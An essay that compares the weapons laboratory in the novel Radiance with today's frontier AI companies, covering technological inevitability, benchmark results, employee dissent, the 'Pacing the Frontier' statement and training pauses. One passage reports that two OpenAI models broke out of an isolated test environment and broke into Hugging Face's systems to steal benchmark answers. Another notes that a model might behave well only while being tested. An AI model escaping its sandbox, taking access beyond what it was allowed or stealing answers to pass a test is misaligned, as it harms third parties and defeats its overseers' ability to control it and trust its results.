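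The review committee picks Quine for his candour because, after a scandal, the Lab needs a director whom Congress will believe. His honesty does not threaten the Lab as long as he has no plan for changing it, and Duchamp observes that he has none. Quine seizes on the new administration's word "stewardship" as if it literally described the Lab's work, which infuriates almost everyone. He has no answer of his own to the loss of testing, so he accepts his staff's answer, Avalon.

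Under this explanation, outsiders can still stop particular projects. In the novel, Washington cancels a series of nuclear tests, and at the real Livermore, work on Excalibur as a weapon ended. Neither decision closed the laboratory, and both times the staff had a replacement ready. To end the work, someone would have had to decide what ten thousand employees should do next. Nobody in the novel does that, including the protesters, at least in what we hear from them.

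The claim that technology advances regardless leads to a bolder one, that the same devices will eventually exist, at the Lab or elsewhere, whoever is director. Quine's story can't confirm this, because nobody closes the Lab to show whether a rival would take over its work, and Quine has his roadside vision when he is exhausted and has just nearly crashed his car. Superbright is also a strange example, because it doesn't work. For much of the novel the puzzle is why money keeps going to a weapon that fails its one honest test. The Lab's need for funding explains this well, and much better than a general tendency of technology to spread.

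### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

Outside the novel, the claim has better support. Kelly's main evidence, in *What Technology Wants* (2010), is that inventors working separately have often invented the same thing at about the same time. One person's refusal would then rarely prevent an invention. He also argues that bans mostly just delay a technology.

The X-ray laser is a weaker example of this than it may seem, because the Soviet physicists who worked on one were following up on the report in *Aviation Week*. The American project may therefore have helped create the Soviet threat that officials used to justify it.

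The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued against inevitability in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They said that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. If all design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover part of the craft, even with the old documents. A test ban alone might cause some of this loss.

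The history of the Soviet bomb gives their argument some support. Spies had supplied detailed information about the American design, yet the Soviet Union still took four years after the war to explode a copy. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, however, so the delay is a poor measure of missing skill. Gusterson's account of younger designers who may never see their work explode is more relevant. Gwern acknowledges the same danger when he says that scientists can lose the "wordless teaching" of their field. This is hard to reconcile with his Technium, because people could interrupt a tendency that depends on each generation teaching the next.

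In Part III, according to Duchamp, the Lab's computers hold pornographic images that encode the classified data of every American nuclear test, so a leak could be very large. But data are the easiest part of the knowledge to transfer. A foreign laboratory that obtained them would save a good deal of work and might still lack people who knew how to use them. Quine backs Avalon, a machine meant to keep such people at the Lab and attract the next generation of them. A few months later, at the end of the novel, he thinks it makes no difference who does the work.

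## How far do today's AI labs resemble the Lab?

Neither Scholz nor Gwern seems to have compared the Lab with the frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable AI models. The point-by-point comparison below is not theirs. Gwern comes closest in his *‘Radiance’ directory*, a reading list for the novel. The list includes an essay warning AI researchers not to repeat two arms races that American scientists entered by mistake.

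Other people who compare AI researchers with weapons scientists usually pick the Manhattan Project. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* describes pressure on the leading companies to see themselves that way, and Forever Wars' *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To* measures Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, against Robert Oppenheimer. Livermore is a less glamorous comparison because the Manhattan Project built a working bomb within a few years, in wartime, whereas the Lab's staff have lost their enemy and need a reason to continue.

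Gwern's writing on AI is hard to reconcile with the fatalism he finds in *Radiance*. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he asks people who want America to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) what they would do next. If America got there a year ahead, every other country would know that it was possible and could steal or imitate the first system. America could sabotage, bomb or buy off its rivals, or do nothing and enjoy a year of fast growth. Gwern suspects that governments would choose some easier stopgap. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb project.

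Secrets leak in this argument, as they do at the end of the novel. But Gwern also treats the race as a decision that leaders could have made differently, and he thinks a country that races may create the rival it feared. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces almost all of a thread he wrote about the downsides of American racing. Gwern (2024) admitted that he was unsure of his view of China, since "China is far away and I don't know any Mandarin". He suggested that readers check it by asking themselves in 18 months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest work because it was plainly better. In late 2026 the strongest models still come from American companies.

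### Scores, setups and stolen answers

Outsiders can test many of the large claims AI companies make about their models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the environments and that the best models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), quotes ARC Prize's confirmation of the result and reports that Astra got the perfect score with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent.

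A model only turns an input into an output. To play a game, it needs other software that shows it the screen in some form, keeps a record of earlier moves and passes its choice back. A setup that keeps a better record, or lets the model write and run small programs, can raise the score without any change to the model. A customer can use the higher score to judge what the model can do with a suitable setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on it, ahead of Astra.

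This looks a little like Thorpe adjusting Quine's simulation until a bright point appeared, since in each case somebody changes the apparatus and the result improves. But Thorpe was fitting the simulation to a false signal, and he could succeed even if there was no beam. A game in ARC-AGI-3 has its own rules, and the AI model either completes it or doesn't. ARC Prize also checked the run and published the lower score, while Highet's guests at the ranch saw only the beryllium readings.

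Outside checking doesn't remove every false signal, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity benchmark they were taking. Like the glow from the oxygen, a score based on stolen answers is an expected reading produced for the wrong reason. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing.

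Claims about safety are closer to Superbright than claims about ability, because nobody has an equivalent of the hydrogen reflectors for safety. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety at Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters". A model that behaves well only during tests would give the same results as one that always behaves well.

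The companies also say they may be close to automating AI research itself, and outsiders have begun to test this. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded its work as they would a conference submission, and rejected both attempts for weak experiments, a lack of new ideas and impenetrable prose. Two papers are a small sample, and models have improved a great deal since. Still, Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and reported its model's failure, whereas Highet would have kept it out of the briefing.

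### Who can object

The Lab classified Slater's letter of resignation, and Livermore's director stopped Woodruff's corrections before they reached Washington. OpenAI once used contracts to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who had left without signing, went on to run the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

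Since January 2026, a California law has forbidden large AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and has required the companies to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Someone with Quine's job, making a computer model agree with test data, might not be covered.

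The lack of state secrecy probably matters more. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he could say why in public. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither the company nor its competitors were acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), two colleagues still at Anthropic then confirmed some of his claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In the novel, nobody at the Lab does anything like this for Slater.

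Coxon had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published in late July 2026. It says that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that abilities may then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down now. Clark put the number of signatories at about 1,337.

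That is a large number of people, but a small part of the workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes a rough count from the first evening that divides each company's signatures by its staff on LinkedIn, giving 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Senior people signed at a higher rate. A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, including 267 from people who withheld their names.

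It is also debatable whether this counts as dissent, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed and their companies endorsed the text. An employee who agrees with the chief executive takes less risk than Woodruff did, although nearly a quarter of the early signatories still preferred to be anonymous. Some comments go further than the statement. One Google employee worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped that any new government powers would not be excessive. The Decoder concluded that signing did not mean agreement.

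Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the race, thought the statement too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as experts disagree about the chance of AI destroying civilisation, the authorities would close the bridge at once. thezvi defended the vague wording as necessary to get so many important people to sign. There was a similar argument at Livermore over the words "quantitative" and "qualitative", though in that case the softer word was the honest one.

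### Why people stay

It is hard to tell from pay why anyone works at an AI company, and the stated reasons are mostly about rivals. Fortune describes a theory that Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely, because no competitor will act as responsibly. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Futures Garden's *The AI Race* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who explained that he doubted "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

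In the 70 public comments on the statement, signatories give other motives. Dotiwalla says he chose his career to make AGI safe. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants America to keep its lead. A colleague, Vie McCoy, hopes AI will help to eliminate disease and death. Only signatories could comment, so this is not a survey. Still, these motives have more moral content than Quine's "It's what I do", and they resemble the belief in deterrence that Gusterson heard from real weapons designers. The comments also show pleasure in technical problems. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

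The argument that others would build it anyway assumes that a rival would do so nearly as soon and would handle the technology worse. The first assumption is convincing for a single company, because several companies have models of similar ability, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest, and customers could switch if one of them closed. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern Branwen says he once thought it was "magical thinking" to expect advanced AI to come from buying enough computers, but a decade of results changed his mind. If he is right, AI depends less than bomb design does on a craft that retiring experts could take with them, and a firm with enough money and chips could replace most of the people who quit. But governments can count and restrict chips more easily than they can restrict ideas.

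The argument is weaker when every company uses it, because its second part, that a rival would handle things worse, can't be true of them all. A leader's progress is also one reason its rivals are close behind. Lawfare gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The leaked report on the X-ray laser had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

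A race may also end, or turn out never to have existed, and then the people who gave it as their reason for the work have to decide whether to stop. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but Germany had given up on building one in 1942. When this became clear to Joseph Rotblat in 1944, he left Los Alamos, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

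People who reject the race argument have a reason to leave an AI company, so those who stay will tend to accept it. This would fit the idea that an organisation selects people who carry on, even if none of them is a careerist. Fortune reports that several researchers have resigned publicly over the past few years. Hubinger fits this pattern less well, because he agrees with much of what Coxon said and still works at an AI company. His case looks more like that of Quine at the start of Part III, a conscientious man who expects to do more good inside the Lab. But Quine had no plan for changing the Lab, while Hubinger's job is to work on the danger.

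### Eleven days, six weeks, three days

AI companies have recently stopped some of their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

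In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No accident had prompted the delay. Livermore's managers, by contrast, had refused to spend six months on a better sensor because the delay would look bad. Amodei's decision also doesn't fit easily with Kaplan's reasoning earlier in the year, since Anthropic delayed while competitors were still moving quickly.

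*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. The estimate comes from comparing a forecasting model's expected arrival dates for those capabilities with and without the delay.

Such a small number makes sense only if most progress doesn't have to wait for this training run. There is good reason to think it doesn't, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not agreed to wait. Anthropic's staff can use the six weeks to find improvements and apply them in January. If other companies copied the delay, the effect could be much larger. The estimate also measures only time, and a few weeks of good security work might be worth more than the days gained. thezvi quotes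 someone who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, though he was imagining six extra months rather than six weeks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the usual explanation for why companies don't stop for longer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. They can avoid this with an agreement that each side can check. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that would verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind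 three state AI safety laws asked them to do this. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. Stephanie Chan of Google pointed out that one obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Governments can already stop particular products. Nolan writes that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. As with the cancelled tests in Part III, each decision held up one project while the organisation carried on with the next.

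### Customers instead of senators

The main puzzle of *Radiance* is why money keeps going to Superbright, a weapon that doesn't work. AI labs present no such puzzle, because their models work and people pay to use them. Customers can stop paying for a model they find useless, a commercial test that was never applied to Superbright. But customers find it much harder to judge whether a model is safe, so a company could succeed commercially for years with unsafe models.

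Most of the money is also private. Highet and Quine both depend on Congress, so they have to promise whatever Congress will fund. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but resisted when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to its Claude model. According to Forever Wars, President Trump then barred the company from all government contracting. Anthropic was still preparing its next large model that November. The Lab could not have survived losing the same customer. But a laboratory with one funder is in principle easier to close, because a single budget vote is enough. No committee has that power over several competing companies and their investors. Toby Scales, a security executive at Google, signed the statement because he did not want "the demands of capital markets" alone to shape AI.

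The leaders also talk differently about danger. Réti and Highet see an enemy as the threat and the weapon as the answer to it. Amodei and the other executives who signed the statement say that their own product may become uncontrollable. Some critics dismiss such warnings as a way of making money, and calling a model dangerously powerful does advertise its power. But the profit motive explains the warnings better than it explains the delay of a product the company could have sold. At least some of the companies' staff still see China as an enemy in Réti's sense, and say that America must not slow down alone.
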